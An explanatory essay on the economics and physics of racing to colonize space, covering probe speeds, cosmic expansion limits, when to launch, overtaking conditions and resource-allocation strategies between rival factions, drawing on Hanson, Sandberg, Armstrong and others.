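# Racing to colonize space: head starts, haste and the burning of the cosmic commons

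## What a colonization wave is and why its speed creates a race

A colonization wave is the spread of settlement outward from one origin, such as the Solar System, through successive generations of spacecraft. No such wave has begun, and no spacecraft has yet reached another star. Economists, astronomers and philosophers study the idea, many of them to explain why nobody from elsewhere has visited Earth. Some also ask what humanity's descendants might do with the cosmic commons, the unowned matter and energy in space that goes to whoever takes it first.

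The craft in most of these studies is a seed probe, which carries no crew. It can land at a new star system, use local rock and starlight to build industry there, and launch copies of itself. Because the launchers have to build only the first probe, a small launch can claim a large region. If every colony founds ten more, the twelfth generation alone will contain a trillion colonies, about four times the number of stars in the Milky Way.

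With copying this easy, speed, not the number of probes, soon limits a wave's growth. By a given date, the wave can have filled at most a sphere whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since launch. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a wave that moves twice as fast covers eight times the space in the same time. Colonies at the frontier, the outermost region the wave has reached, still have unclaimed systems ahead of them, while those far behind it are mostly surrounded by claimed ones.

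A wave moves more slowly than its probes, because each generation has to stop and build. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) divides the time between generations into the flight, the delay in stopping, and the years of growth before a colony launches its own probes. Longer hops make the wave faster, provided the probes survive them, because the wave stops less often. If probes fly at half the speed of light and each generation needs 40 years to stop, grow and launch, a hop of 10 light-years adds 20 years of flight, and the wave advances at a sixth of light speed. With hops of 1,000 light-years, it advances at 0.49 of light speed.

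### Speed and its price

Nothing with mass can travel at the speed of light, written *c*. A probe can only get closer to it, and the price of getting closer rises steeply. The Lorentz factor shows how steeply. For a probe with speed *v* it is

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and a probe of mass *m* carries kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc². The last column of the table sets that energy against the 12 trillion watts that humanity now controls, a figure from Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

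| Speed | Lorentz factor | Kinetic energy per kilogram | Humanity's entire power supply would deliver it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1.15 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 19 minutes |
| 0.9c | 2.29 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ J | 2.7 hours |
| 0.99c | 7.09 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 13 hours |
| 0.9999c | 70.7 | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ J | 6 days |

Going from 0.99c to 0.9999c makes a probe about one per cent faster but takes more than eleven times the kinetic energy. That would seem wasteful for a lone traveller, but over a million light-years the faster probe arrives about ten thousand years earlier, which may decide who gets a galaxy if a rival is also heading there. More energy would always make a probe slightly faster, so a contest over speed can in principle use almost any amount of energy.

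A real probe would need more energy than the table shows, because the table leaves out braking. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that even a perfect rocket, one that turned all its fuel into light, would need almost 20 kilograms at launch for every kilogram brought to rest from a Lorentz factor of 10. The thin gas between the stars would also heat a fast probe, striking it as a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, while a metre-long needle with a front of one square centimetre could get to 96 before becoming that hot. The bottom row of the table is therefore conceivable only for some shapes of probe.

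### The reachable universe

The expansion of space carries distant galaxies away from one another. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, dark energy of constant density makes the expansion accelerate, so a light signal leaving Earth today can reach the nearer galaxies but never the farthest. Ord puts the boundary at galaxies that are now 16.5 billion light-years away, with about 20 billion galaxies inside it. A probe that maintains a fraction F of light speed gets F times as far and so can reach F³ times as many galaxies, or one in a thousand at 0.1c. Each year the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about a light-year and about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach. In roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain reachable. The yearly loss is only one part in five billion, so expansion alone gives hardly any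 reason to hurry, but a rival gives a much stronger one.

All this assumes that dark energy stays roughly as it is, which cosmologists have begun to doubt. *Everyone wants something better than ΛCDM* (2025) recounts how the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team combined its measurements of cosmic distances with other data and found evidence, at more than three standard deviations, that dark energy changes over time. That signal might be misleading. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a lumpy universe with unchanging dark energy (a cosmological constant), and one of them inferred values consistent with DESI's. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports hints of a remote possibility that the universe's expansion will one day reverse.

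Ord's results would still hold if dark energy changed modestly, because any continued acceleration leaves the number of reachable galaxies finite. If the acceleration stopped for good while expansion went on, that limit would disappear. Two rivals who wanted the same nearby galaxy would still race for it, but the loser would have more places to go instead.

### What one solar system can launch

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out in *Eternity in six hours* what it would take to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. They concluded that one solar system could supply far more than is needed.

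To supply the plan's power, automated machinery first takes apart the planet Mercury and turns it into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first square kilometre of collectors powers the mining for the next batch, which powers the mining for the one after that, and so on. Even if each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit, Mercury is used up in about 31 years, with most of its mass going in the last four. Fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate a projectile with magnetic fields, then fire the probes at full speed, so the probes carry fuel only for braking.

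Each probe delivers a self-copying payload of 30 grams. The rocket that stops it can weigh far more, depending on the engine. Armstrong and Sandberg pair each engine with a speed from which it can reasonably brake, and also consider a probe with no main rocket that relies on cosmic expansion to slow it down. They assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99c, because at that speed a collision with a single speck of dust can destroy a probe.

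| Braking method | Launch speed | Probe mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Cosmic expansion | 0.99c | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 755 years |

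The launch times assume that the whole Dyson swarm is used only to launch probes, with collectors one-third efficient and launchers half efficient. The six hours in the title is the launch time for the fusion design, which needs the most energy of the four. Armstrong and Sandberg count 4.1 billion reachable galaxies to Ord's 20 billion, mainly because they include only bright galaxies, and partly because their probes coast and so lose speed as the universe expands. Probes can recover much of that loss by stopping to accelerate again. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c gets 86 per cent farther if it does this every billion years.

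The 30-gram figure is a guess based on nature, but the conclusion barely depends on it. An acorn can weigh a single gram and grow into an oak, but nobody knows how to make a machine of that size that builds a factory on an asteroid. The 500-tonne payload in the last column comes from a cautious 1980 design and is nearly 17 million times heavier. Using it lengthens the launch from hours to thousands of years, which is still negligible compared with the flight time.

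Dust is a more serious worry, because the number of probes needed for each galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dangerous grains. The most distant galaxies require roughly 31 probes each at 0.99c, and ten times as much dust would raise that to about 10¹⁵. A fission rocket that had to brake from 0.99c would be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design.

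The plan also differs from the wave in Hanson's model, where colonists advance by comparatively short hops over a great many generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their target galaxies and spread from there to the stars, so two or three generations reach nearly everything. The plan's low energy requirement matters most for a race. If a universe-wide launch takes hours of one star's output, a single faction in a civilization that has spread over several stars could carry it out alone.

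### The three premises of a race

Cheap launches and a finite prize do not yet make a race. For that, three further things have to be true:

1. An unclaimed star system goes to whoever arrives first.
2. Whoever arrives can keep it.
3. Rivals cannot bind one another to some other way of dividing the systems up.

Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an unsettled system first gets to claim it. He supposes that nobody enforces property rights there, because enforcement seems especially hard against probes moving at a substantial fraction of light speed. This is plausible for probes already in flight. But if some authority could assign systems in advance and enforce those assignments, arriving early would bring no benefit, and any resources spent on extra speed would be wasted.

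The assumption that whoever claims a system can keep it deserves more scrutiny than it has received. Hanson ignores any variation in the effort needed to defend a system, and Sandberg assumes that claimed resources can't be taken, partly because a holder could destroy them rather than surrender them. If latecomers could take systems by force, a slower and better-armed second wave might do better than a fast first one, and the race would depend on strength as much as speed.

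Parties seem unable to make binding agreements once they have scattered. Sandberg writes that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances. A speaker on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, concludes that people might want to settle now what should hold for all their descendants, while everyone still lives on or near one planet. Groups that share a planet can inspect one another's launchers, trade, threaten and sign treaties, and nothing in the physics shows that they must fail to reach an agreement before anyone leaves.

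### Rivals at home and rivals from elsewhere

The literature grew out of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and it often conflates competition between civilizations with competition within one. Hanson wanted to know what a region of space would look like after a colonization wave had passed, and added that the same analysis might inform us about our own distant descendants. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why the sky looks empty if intelligent life could easily have filled it. But several of their reasons for expecting expansion concern factions within a single civilization. Some factions would want to settle the universe and others to escape from a dominant group, and that group might then send "police probes" to most of the galaxies in reach just to get there before the dissidents. In a later paper, Sandberg asks what happens if the competitor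 is another fraction of one's own civilization, and treats alien competitors separately.

The two contests are worth separating because different factors decide them. Civilizations with different origins may start millions of years and millions of light-years apart, unaware of each other. Where their waves meet depends on when and where they start as well as on their speed, and how far out it makes sense to aim depends on how common civilizations are. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that higher speed helps a young civilization only up to a point if it can already see another one expanding when it sets out.

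Rivals from one civilization, the main subject here, start from practically the same place. They know about each other, probably draw on much the same science, and may be ready to launch only years or decades apart. Since their probes cover the same distance to any target, the order of arrival depends on when each side launches and how fast its probes travel.

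## Whether a later launch can overtake an earlier one

Suppose a probe sets off at speed v₁ for a star L light-years away, and a rival sends a faster probe to the same star d years later, at speed v₂. With speeds written as fractions of light speed, the first probe arrives L/v₁ years after its launch. The second arrives d + L/v₂ years after that same moment, so it gets there first if

d < L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

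Sandberg uses this condition to work out how long a group can wait for better technology without arriving later. On a journey of a billion light-years, a probe already close to light speed can make up for a year's delay by travelling one part in a billion faster.

The right-hand side grows in proportion to distance, so a faster probe launched later can overtake an earlier one if the flight is long enough. For example, if a probe at 0.99c has a ten-year head start over a pursuer at 0.9999c, the pursuer gains a year in every 100 light-years and draws level about 1,000 light-years out. The earlier probe reaches first only the stars nearer than that.

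### The largest head start a pursuer can beat

No pursuer can travel faster than light. Putting v₂ = c into the condition therefore gives the largest head start that anyone could ever beat, whatever they invent later:

d = L(1/v₁ − 1)

This is the first probe's lag behind light, or how much later the probe arrives than a light signal sent at its launch. The figures below are illustrative and treat space as static.

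| Speed of the first probe | To the nearest star (4.25 light-years) | Over 50,000 light-years | Over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4.25 years | 50,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 0.9c | 5.7 months | 5,600 years | 111 million years |
| 0.99c | 16 days | 505 years | 10 million years |
| 0.9999c | under 4 hours | 5 years | 100,000 years |

A probe that leaves at 0.99c with a one-year head start cannot be overtaken on its way to the nearest star, but if it is crossing half the galaxy, a faster rival could leave five centuries later and still arrive first. Whether a later launch can overtake an earlier one therefore depends on the probes' speeds, the delay between launches and the distance to the target.

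The shortest times in the table are somewhat unrealistic, because the formula leaves out braking, which could easily take longer than 16 days. A real pursuer also lags behind light, so the head start it can beat is the difference between the two lags. Over 50,000 light-years, a probe at 0.99c lags light by 505 years and a pursuer at 0.9999c lags it by 5, so the pursuer can make up 500 years.

If both sides have reached the same top speed, even a day's head start lasts all the way to every target. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) argues that any ambitious civilization will probably run into a very similar practical speed limit. Rivals from one planet share most of their science, so their limits should be even closer. A later launch could then overtake an earlier one only while probes were still improving, or if the earlier group had chosen to fly slower than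 the limit. It is less clear how sharp the limit would be. In Sandberg's model of dust damage, doubling a probe's mass lets it survive at a speed where the gap below light speed is a quarter as large, so a group willing to build heavier probes could keep gaining a little speed.

### Kennedy's wait calculation

Present spacecraft are far from any such limit. At the speed of New Horizons, the probe that flew past Pluto, a trip to Proxima Centauri would take about 100,000 years, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). The same paper lists two designs that would be thousands of times faster: Project Daedalus, a study of a fusion rocket that could in theory reach 0.12c, and Breakthrough Starshot, a proposal to push very small sails to 0.2c with lasers on Earth. A successor to one of these designs would almost certainly overtake a spacecraft launched today. In a 1944 story by A. E. van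 Vogt, travellers spend 500 years on the way to Alpha Centauri and find it already full of people who left after them.

Kennedy (2006) called this problem an incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel*. If travellers always expect a faster ship to pass them, they may put off leaving for as long as progress continues. Kennedy argued that the wait has a definite end, which anyone who knows the rate of progress can calculate.

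The calculation assumes that attainable speed doubles every h years. If the journey would take τ₀ years at today's speed, a ship that leaves t years from now arrives in year

T = t + τ₀/2^(t/h)

At first, each year of waiting cuts the flight by far more than a year. The saving shrinks as the flight gets shorter, and the best time to leave is when waiting another year would save exactly one year of travel. Setting the derivative of T to zero shows that this happens when the flight takes h/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. This holds for any target and any starting speed, as long as speeds stay well below that of light.

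Kennedy's example is a six-light-year trip to Barnard's Star. The initial attainable speed is 150 kilometres per second, about ten times that of New Horizons, and the trip would take 12,000 years at that speed. If speed doubles every century, the best plan is to wait about 635 years and then fly for 145, according to figures that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes from the paper. The ship then arrives around year 780. In another of Kennedy's cases, which the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams quotes, the ship waits until year 690 and flies for only 100 years, but arrives in year 790.

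Travellers who leave at the minimum, the departure time that gives the earliest arrival, will find their destination empty. Those who leave at some other time and still find it empty can infer that progress at home has slowed or stopped. Kennedy therefore thought it irrational to stay at home merely for fear of being passed, because if growth falters, the early ship may have left at the right time. In *The Wait Calculation*, Kennedy (2013) applied the argument to competing missions. Only the first to arrive can count on a return on their investment, and since no international law would operate between the stars, Kennedy saw precise timing as the only way to escape predators en route or at the destination.

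That claim seems too strong, because the minimum beats only other departures on the same growth curve, and competitors may be on different ones. A group whose engines improve faster, or that has more energy to use, can leave after the supposed best date and still arrive first. To judge whether such a rival could overtake it, a launcher needs the overtaking condition and an estimate of the rival's speed.

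The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, drew a curve from an 1804 steam locomotive at one metre per second to Voyager 1 at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. On that curve top speed doubles every 15 years, not every 100. A flight that would take a century at the speed available now is then worth delaying by only 33 years, for an arrival in year 55, and a flight that would take less than about 22 years is not worth delaying at all. (Heller puts Kennedy's own minimum at 712 years, but a doubling time of a century gives about 780.)

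Heller warns that small changes in the assumed growth have dramatic effects, and he only works out what follows if the trend continues. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because the speed at which craft leave the Solar System has not risen smoothly. No craft launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left faster. Starshot would be a jump of about 150 years along Heller's curve, and a civilization that expects jumps of that size can't work out its best launch date from an average growth rate.

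A reader of Centauri Dreams raised another difficulty, which is that engineers have to build slow machines before they can build fast ones, so the technology stops advancing if everybody waits. Kennedy replied that innovation is a product of general growth. That is a fair answer for one small mission, whose decision to wait hardly affects progress, but it works less well for a whole civilization deciding whether to have a space programme.

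Whatever the right rate, a period of rapid progress would let later probes overtake earlier ones. *SETI in 2022* (2024) reports an argument by Smith that the first probe to reach a system might be the most advanced, because launching earlier means launching a less sophisticated probe. A launcher who hurried to leave the Solar System first could then reach the star after everyone else.

### The earliest-arrival launch date

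Probe speeds can't keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller assumes that kinetic energy grows exponentially instead, with each further gain in energy adding less speed. The effect is small for nearby stars. Once 0.2c is available, there is no point in delaying a launch to Alpha Centauri, while the best time to launch to 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light-years away, is 25 years later, at 0.57c.

Over longer distances the light-speed limit changes the answer completely, and a simpler curve brings this out. As an illustration, suppose the speed attainable t years from now is

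v(t) = c(1 − 0.5e^(−t/50))

The speed available to new probes starts at half the speed of light, and the remaining gap to light speed shrinks by 63 per cent every 50 years. For a target 100 light-years away, a probe launched at once arrives in year 200. One launched in year 31 flies at 0.73c and arrives in year 168, the earliest possible date. Launching a decade or two before or after year 31 delays arrival by only a few years, with launches in years 20 and 50 arriving in years 170 and 173. A probe launched in year 100 arrives in year 207, later than the one launched at once.

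The same curve gives a different best date for each distance.

| Distance | Best wait | Speed at launch | Arrival after the best wait | Arrival if launched at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 light-years | none | 0.5c | year 50 | year 50 |
| 100 light-years | 31 years | 0.73c | year 168 | year 200 |
| 1,000 light-years | 120 years | 0.954c | year 1,168 | year 2,000 |
| 50,000 light-years | 311 years | 0.999c | year 50,361 | year 100,000 |
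| 1 million light-years | 460 years | 0.99995c | year 1,000,511 | year 2,000,000 |

A group that sent all its probes in year zero could be sure of being first only to the stars within 25 light-years. A rival on the same curve could beat it to all the others by launching to the nearer stars first and the farther ones later. The best launch date therefore depends on how far away the star is, and a colonization programme with enough energy can launch early to nearby stars and late to distant ones.

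The best wait grows slowly with distance. For distant targets, going ten times as far adds only about 115 years to it, because the probe is already so close to light speed that more waiting adds little speed. Even for a target a billion light-years away, the best wait on this curve is about 806 years. But that launch would need a Lorentz factor above 3,000, and heating limits Sandberg's needle-shaped probe to 96. If an obstacle like this capped speed at 0.9999c, waiting longer than 426 years would bring no gain for any target.

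Faster progress shortens the wait further. If the 50 years in the formula is replaced with one year, the best wait for a million light-years falls from 460 years to 13. Kennedy expected accelerating growth to strengthen the incentive trap. In one sense it does, because a probe launched slightly too early loses much more, but the trap would also end much sooner. These dates don't account for fear of a rival, which can make a group launch before its own best date.

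### Passing a frontier that stops to rebuild

The cases so far involve probes that fly straight to their targets. A colonization wave that advances by short hops loses time at every stop, which makes it much easier to overtake.

In another illustrative case, a wave's probes fly at 0.9c in hops of 50 light-years and pause for 50 years at each stop. Covering 10,000 light-years takes 200 hops, with 11,100 years of flight and almost 10,000 years of pauses, so the frontier advances at only 0.47c. A single probe flying non-stop at 0.9c could leave more than 9,000 years after the wave and still arrive first. The pauses delay the wave by about a year per light-year, so a non-stop probe launched 1,000 years late passes the frontier roughly 1,000 light-years out.

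Pauses account for nearly all the lost speed, and zigzagging between stars for very little. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) describes a simulated settlement of a galaxy like the Milky Way, in which the path to the last site settled was very close to a straight line. Nobody knows how long the pauses would be. Armstrong and Sandberg's machinery takes 31 years to dismantle Mercury, but the 1980 design behind their 500-tonne payload would need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. With pauses of 500 years, the wave in the example would advance at only 0.09c, although its probes still flew at 0.9c.

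Passing the frontier this way doesn't require better technology, so the frontier's owner can do it too. The owner can send non-stop probes to distant stars while starting to hop between the near ones, and a rival who leaves later at the same speed will never catch those probes. Armstrong and Sandberg recommend direct flights for much the same reason. Once a probe is coasting, a distant star is hardly harder to reach than a near one, apart from the longer wait and the greater risk of a collision.

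Colonies at the frontier might also be able to respond. If a pursuer leaves the home system at 0.9c, light from its launch reaches a colony 1,000 light-years away 111 years before the pursuer does. A colony that could detect the launch and build a probe in 50 years would have time to send its own non-stop probe, starting 1,000 light-years from the home system. If the pursuer travelled at 0.9999c, the colony would have five weeks. Stopping can also help the owner, because a colony that gathers enough energy can launch its next probe faster than the last. The rival's best chance is against an owner who keeps to short hops at a fixed speed, either from habit or because its probes can't survive longer flights.

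### When cosmic expansion makes a lead permanent

In static space, a pursuer who loses the race but keeps going will eventually reach every settlement, even if the settlers have had a million years to prepare. In an expanding universe, the pursuer may never arrive.

In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) asked what happens when a powerful group tries to constrain a weaker one in deep space. They assumed that both groups can turn any new resources into further industry. They concluded that the most likely courses of action are an exodus at a large fraction of light speed to escape pursuit, or a mass expansion to claim as much as possible, which could also stop others from escaping. Sandberg, citing that work, adds that one group can permanently outrun another by settling farther away than the other can ever reach. Even the slower group can do this if it has a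 large enough head start in time or space.

A coasting probe's launch speed limits how far it can ever travel. For speeds well below that of light, *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) gives this limit, as measured today, as v/(1.7H₀), where v is the launch speed and H₀ is the present rate of cosmic expansion. A probe launched at 0.1c would never get beyond about 800 million light-years. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fuller calculation, the limit is about 4 billion light-years at 0.5c, 7.6 billion at 0.8c and 13.3 billion at 0.99c. Someone who left at 0.99c could therefore settle galaxies that a pursuer coasting at 0.8c would never reach, even if both left on the same day. More than four-fifths of the galaxies within the faster probe's reach are beyond the slower one's.

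Such an escape may not be final, because the pursuer might launch a better probe later or stop along the way to accelerate again. To be safe from anything the pursuer could ever build, the leader has to settle where even a light signal sent at the pursuer's departure would never arrive. Ord puts that boundary at 16.5 billion light-years, and it moves inward by only about a light-year each year. A leader who maintained 0.9999c would therefore need a head start of 1.65 million years to settle beyond it, and one travelling at 0.99c would need roughly 165 million years.

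Rivals from the same planet would hardly ever have leads like that. If they have the same top speed, close to that of light, a head start of 1,000 years puts about 3,000 of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of the follower's reach. A lasting difference in speed matters far more. If one side could maintain 0.9999c and the other could never exceed 0.99c, nearly 3 per cent of those galaxies, close to 600 million, would be reachable only by the faster side, even if both launched at the same time.

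Colonies can also lose the ability to contact home while probes from home can still reach them. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that if a civilization expands faster than about 0.26c, colonies in most of the space it eventually fills will never be able to send a signal home. A civilization that expands at a constant fraction F of light speed fills a sphere with a radius of F times 16.5 billion light-years, but only colonies within 1/(1 + F) of that radius are founded early enough for a message to get back. Their share of the volume is 1/(1 + F)³, which falls to one half at F = 0.26 and to about one eighth near light speed. A home government could send police probes after emigrants and never learn whether the probes had caught anyone, which is a serious problem for any law meant to bind settlers after they leave.

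If cosmic expansion stopped accelerating for good, none of these escapes would be permanent, but the pursuer might still arrive billions of years too late to be first.

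## Two rivals starting from the same place

Suppose two groups from one civilization launch on the same day, with the same technology, toward the same stars. Neither has a head start, so the faster group arrives first, and each group's speed depends on the resources it can use. In *Space races*, Sandberg concludes that the group with more resources gets everywhere first, unless the other surprises it.

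### How resources turn into speed

Sandberg measures a group's resources as a single mass, R. The group builds probes out of a fraction f of that mass and converts all the rest into launch energy. Accelerating the probes to a Lorentz factor γ takes (γ − 1)fRc² of energy, and the remaining mass supplies (1 − f)Rc². Setting the two equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that puts half its mass into probes can launch them at 0.87c. If it puts in only a tenth, the probes fly at 0.995c, but there are a fifth as many. If a group with total resources R launches N probes of mass m each, the fraction of its mass in probes is f = Nm/R. The Lorentz factor is then R/(Nm), so for a fixed fleet it rises in proportion to resources.

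| Resources, as a multiple of the fleet's mass | Lorentz factor | Speed | Lag behind light over a million light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.866c | 155,000 years |
| 3 | 3 | 0.943c | 61,000 years |
| 6 | 6 | 0.986c | 14,000 years |
| 12 | 12 | 0.997c | 3,500 years |

If one side has the resources to reach a Lorentz factor of 3, a side with twice the resources can reach 6, and it arrives at a target a million light-years away about 46,000 years earlier. With only 1 per cent more resources, it would arrive about 1,300 years earlier. Since both sides start from the same place, the side with more resources gets to every target first, so a 51–49 split of resources ends with that side holding everything.

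Sandberg shows that a group with no rival would finish settling a whole sphere soonest if all its probes arrived at the same time, because any energy used to get nearby probes there early could have sped up the distant ones. A probe sent a tenth of the way out would then travel at a tenth of the top speed. A rival could beat that probe using very little energy, so a group that fears a rival has to use extra energy on the systems closest to home.

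The budget assumes perfect conversion of mass into energy, which no known machine achieves, but the poorer side would still be slower if both sides had less efficient engines. If only 1 per cent of the remaining mass became kinetic energy, the sides with three and six times their fleet's mass would fly at 0.20c and 0.30c. They would reach a destination a million light-years away 1.8 million years apart, because extra energy adds much more speed when a probe is far below the speed of light. The poorer side could overcome its disadvantage with better engines than its rival's, since the energy that ends up in the probes is what counts.

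Braking narrows the gap somewhat, because the launch mass a probe needs to stop rises roughly in proportion to γ, so γ grows only about as fast as the square root of resources. A side at γ = 3 that doubles its resources reaches about 4.2. Over a million light-years, it still arrives 31,000 years earlier than it would at γ = 3.

### Sending fewer, faster probes

The poorer side can reach some targets first by concentrating its resources on them. Say there are 100 equally distant targets and the richer side has 80 per cent of the resources. If both sides send one probe to each target, the richer side's probes might fly at γ = 8 and the poorer side's at γ = 2. But if the poorer side puts all its resources into 20 of the targets, its probes fly at γ = 10 and arrive there first.

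Sandberg replies that a richer side that knows about this plan can make the same adjustment and still win, although it may have to give up some targets at first. In this example it wouldn't have to give up any, because it could send probes at γ = 11 to the 20 contested targets and still send them at γ = 7.25 to the other 80. The poorer side would have nothing left to send to those 80.

The richer side has to learn of the launch in time, though. Over 100 light-years, a probe at γ = 11 gains only 32 days on one at γ = 10, so it has to leave within about a month of the slower probe. After 184 days, nothing could catch the first probe before it arrived. For a target 100,000 light-years away, that limit is about 500 years. Surprise is therefore much more useful for taking nearby stars than distant ones.

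### Keeping the targets secret

If neither side can see where the other is aiming, the race resembles the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Borel proposed in 1921. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, describes two players dividing limited resources among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever puts more on a battlefield wins it. In a space race, the battlefields are stars, and the resources are the mass and energy behind each probe.

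The richer side can be sure of winning every target only if it can put more resources on each one than the poorer side has in total. With 100 targets, that would take over 100 times the poorer side's resources. A side with four times as much must expect to lose some targets. If it spreads its resources evenly, at γ = 8 everywhere, the poorer side can take as many as 24.

It can cut that loss by varying its own speeds unpredictably. Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, give the result for a version of the game in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. The weaker side can expect to win a fraction of the total value equal to half the ratio of its resources to its opponent's, or one eighth with 20 against 80. It can do this by choosing a quarter of the targets at random, ignoring the rest, and spending unpredictable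 amounts on the chosen ones that match its rival's spending on average. It then wins about half of the targets it chose.

In a two-sided race, it would be a mistake for the poorer side to announce a claim in the hope that its rival will go elsewhere. Chandan, Paarporn and Marden (2020), in *When showing your hand pays off*, modelled a player who publicly commits resources to one battlefield, leaving the opponent to match the commitment or withdraw. They proved that the weaker of two players never gains by doing this, however valuable the battlefield. When two players face a common opponent on separate fronts, an announcement sometimes helps the player who makes it, because the opponent may move resources to the other front. An open claim could therefore make sense in a race with three or more sides.

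It might also help to know better than the rival which systems are worth having, but only up to a point. According to *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019), a weaker player with better information never comes out ahead when there are only two battlefields. With more battlefields, the stronger player can guarantee itself half the value if it can commit more than its opponent's whole budget to each of half of them. For 100 battlefields that takes 50 times the resources, so a four-to-one advantage gives no such guarantee.

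### What a hidden foothold is worth

A hidden launch might win more than the one system it reaches. Suppose two rival AI systems each run a fleet, and the weaker fleet secretly heads for Wolf 359, a star 7.9 light-years away. The trip takes about 16 years at 0.5c, and a pursuer at 0.9c would need about nine, so the weaker side has to hide its destination for about seven years. After arriving, it can build industry and launch again. Ross 128 is 3.8 light-years from Wolf 359, so the weaker fleet would have a shorter trip there than a stronger fleet that had meanwhile taken Lalande 21185, which is 6.6 light-years from Ross 128. By repeating this from star to star, the weaker side might keep part of the galaxy.

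That works against a rival who advances by short hops, but much less well against one who launches directly to distant stars. A straight flight from the Sun is never longer than a route through Wolf 359, so if both sides fly equally fast, the direct probes will arrive first everywhere except at Wolf 359 itself.

A foothold's room to expand also depends on where its rivals are. Olson calculates that the boundary between two expanding civilizations is a hyperboloid, an open surface, so a foothold with a single rival on one side has unlimited room on the other. If rivals surround the foothold, its boundaries with them could together enclose only a few stars. To keep a large region, the weaker side would need either a foothold near the outer edge of its rival's territory or enough energy to fly faster from its foothold. It would also have to hold the foothold's system against an attack.

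Other galaxies offer better hiding places, because a probe could pick its star at random late in the flight. A rival that knew which galaxy the probe was heading for might still not know which of the galaxy's billions of stars to protect. But a richer side that arrived 46,000 years earlier would have had time to spread across much of the galaxy, so the chosen star might already be taken.

Stronger groups may also have reasons to hide. *Hidden universal expansion* suggests that an expanding civilization might conceal its large engineering works so that other civilizations don't flee before it has surrounded them. A commenter replies that speed matters more than stealth, since anyone who wants to settle the universe should launch as fast as possible whatever they see. This is a good reply when the rivals are distant aliens, but a neighbour who sees a launch can also learn which star to aim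 at.

### Harvesting nearby systems before a long dash

The poorer side's most promising plan is to gather more resources before the long flight. In Sandberg's example, group 1 has 80 per cent of one solar system's resources and group 2 has the other 20 per cent. Group 1 launches straight for a destination 200 light-years away, flies at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take it 361 years.

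Group 2 takes over nearby systems first. Sandberg assumes that each cubic light-year contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources, so the total grows with the cube of the time spent spreading. Group 2 then pools these resources for a fast dash to the destination and can arrive in year 214. If it harvests for less than about seven years, it won't have enough energy to overtake group 1, and if it harvests for more than 40, group 1 will be too far ahead. By Sandberg's formula, the best time to stop is after about 12 years. By then group 2 has spread less than seven light-years and gathered nearly five solar systems' worth of resources, about six times what group 1 started with, and can travel to the destination at more than 0.98c.

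Sandberg calls group 1's choice a major strategic mistake. With its larger budget, it could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems, claimed them and then launched probes to distant ones. At the speeds in the example, it would have reached the nearest star two and a half years before group 2. Harvesting nearby systems first therefore beats a careless rival, but it doesn't help the poorer side against a richer one that does the same. It also makes the few nearest stars disproportionately important, because whoever gets them has the resources to fly faster to everything else.

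The example's numbers are hard to take literally. To get these speeds, Sandberg leaves the resources needed to build the probes out of the budget, and the fleet would have to weigh as much as an entire solar system, which is more than either group could build from its share. The example also assumes that group 2 can use captured resources at once. Sandberg recognizes that a long delay could defeat the strategy, and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years for putting a system's resources to use. With that delay, group 2 could not win at 200 light-years, because 40 years is already the longest it can wait before leaving. By the same formula, it would have a chance only beyond about 275 light-years.

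Such a delay hardly matters on much longer flights. If the destination were two million light-years away, group 1, travelling at 0.83c, would arrive about 400,000 years later than light would, so group 2 could spend centuries gathering resources and still have a chance to overtake.

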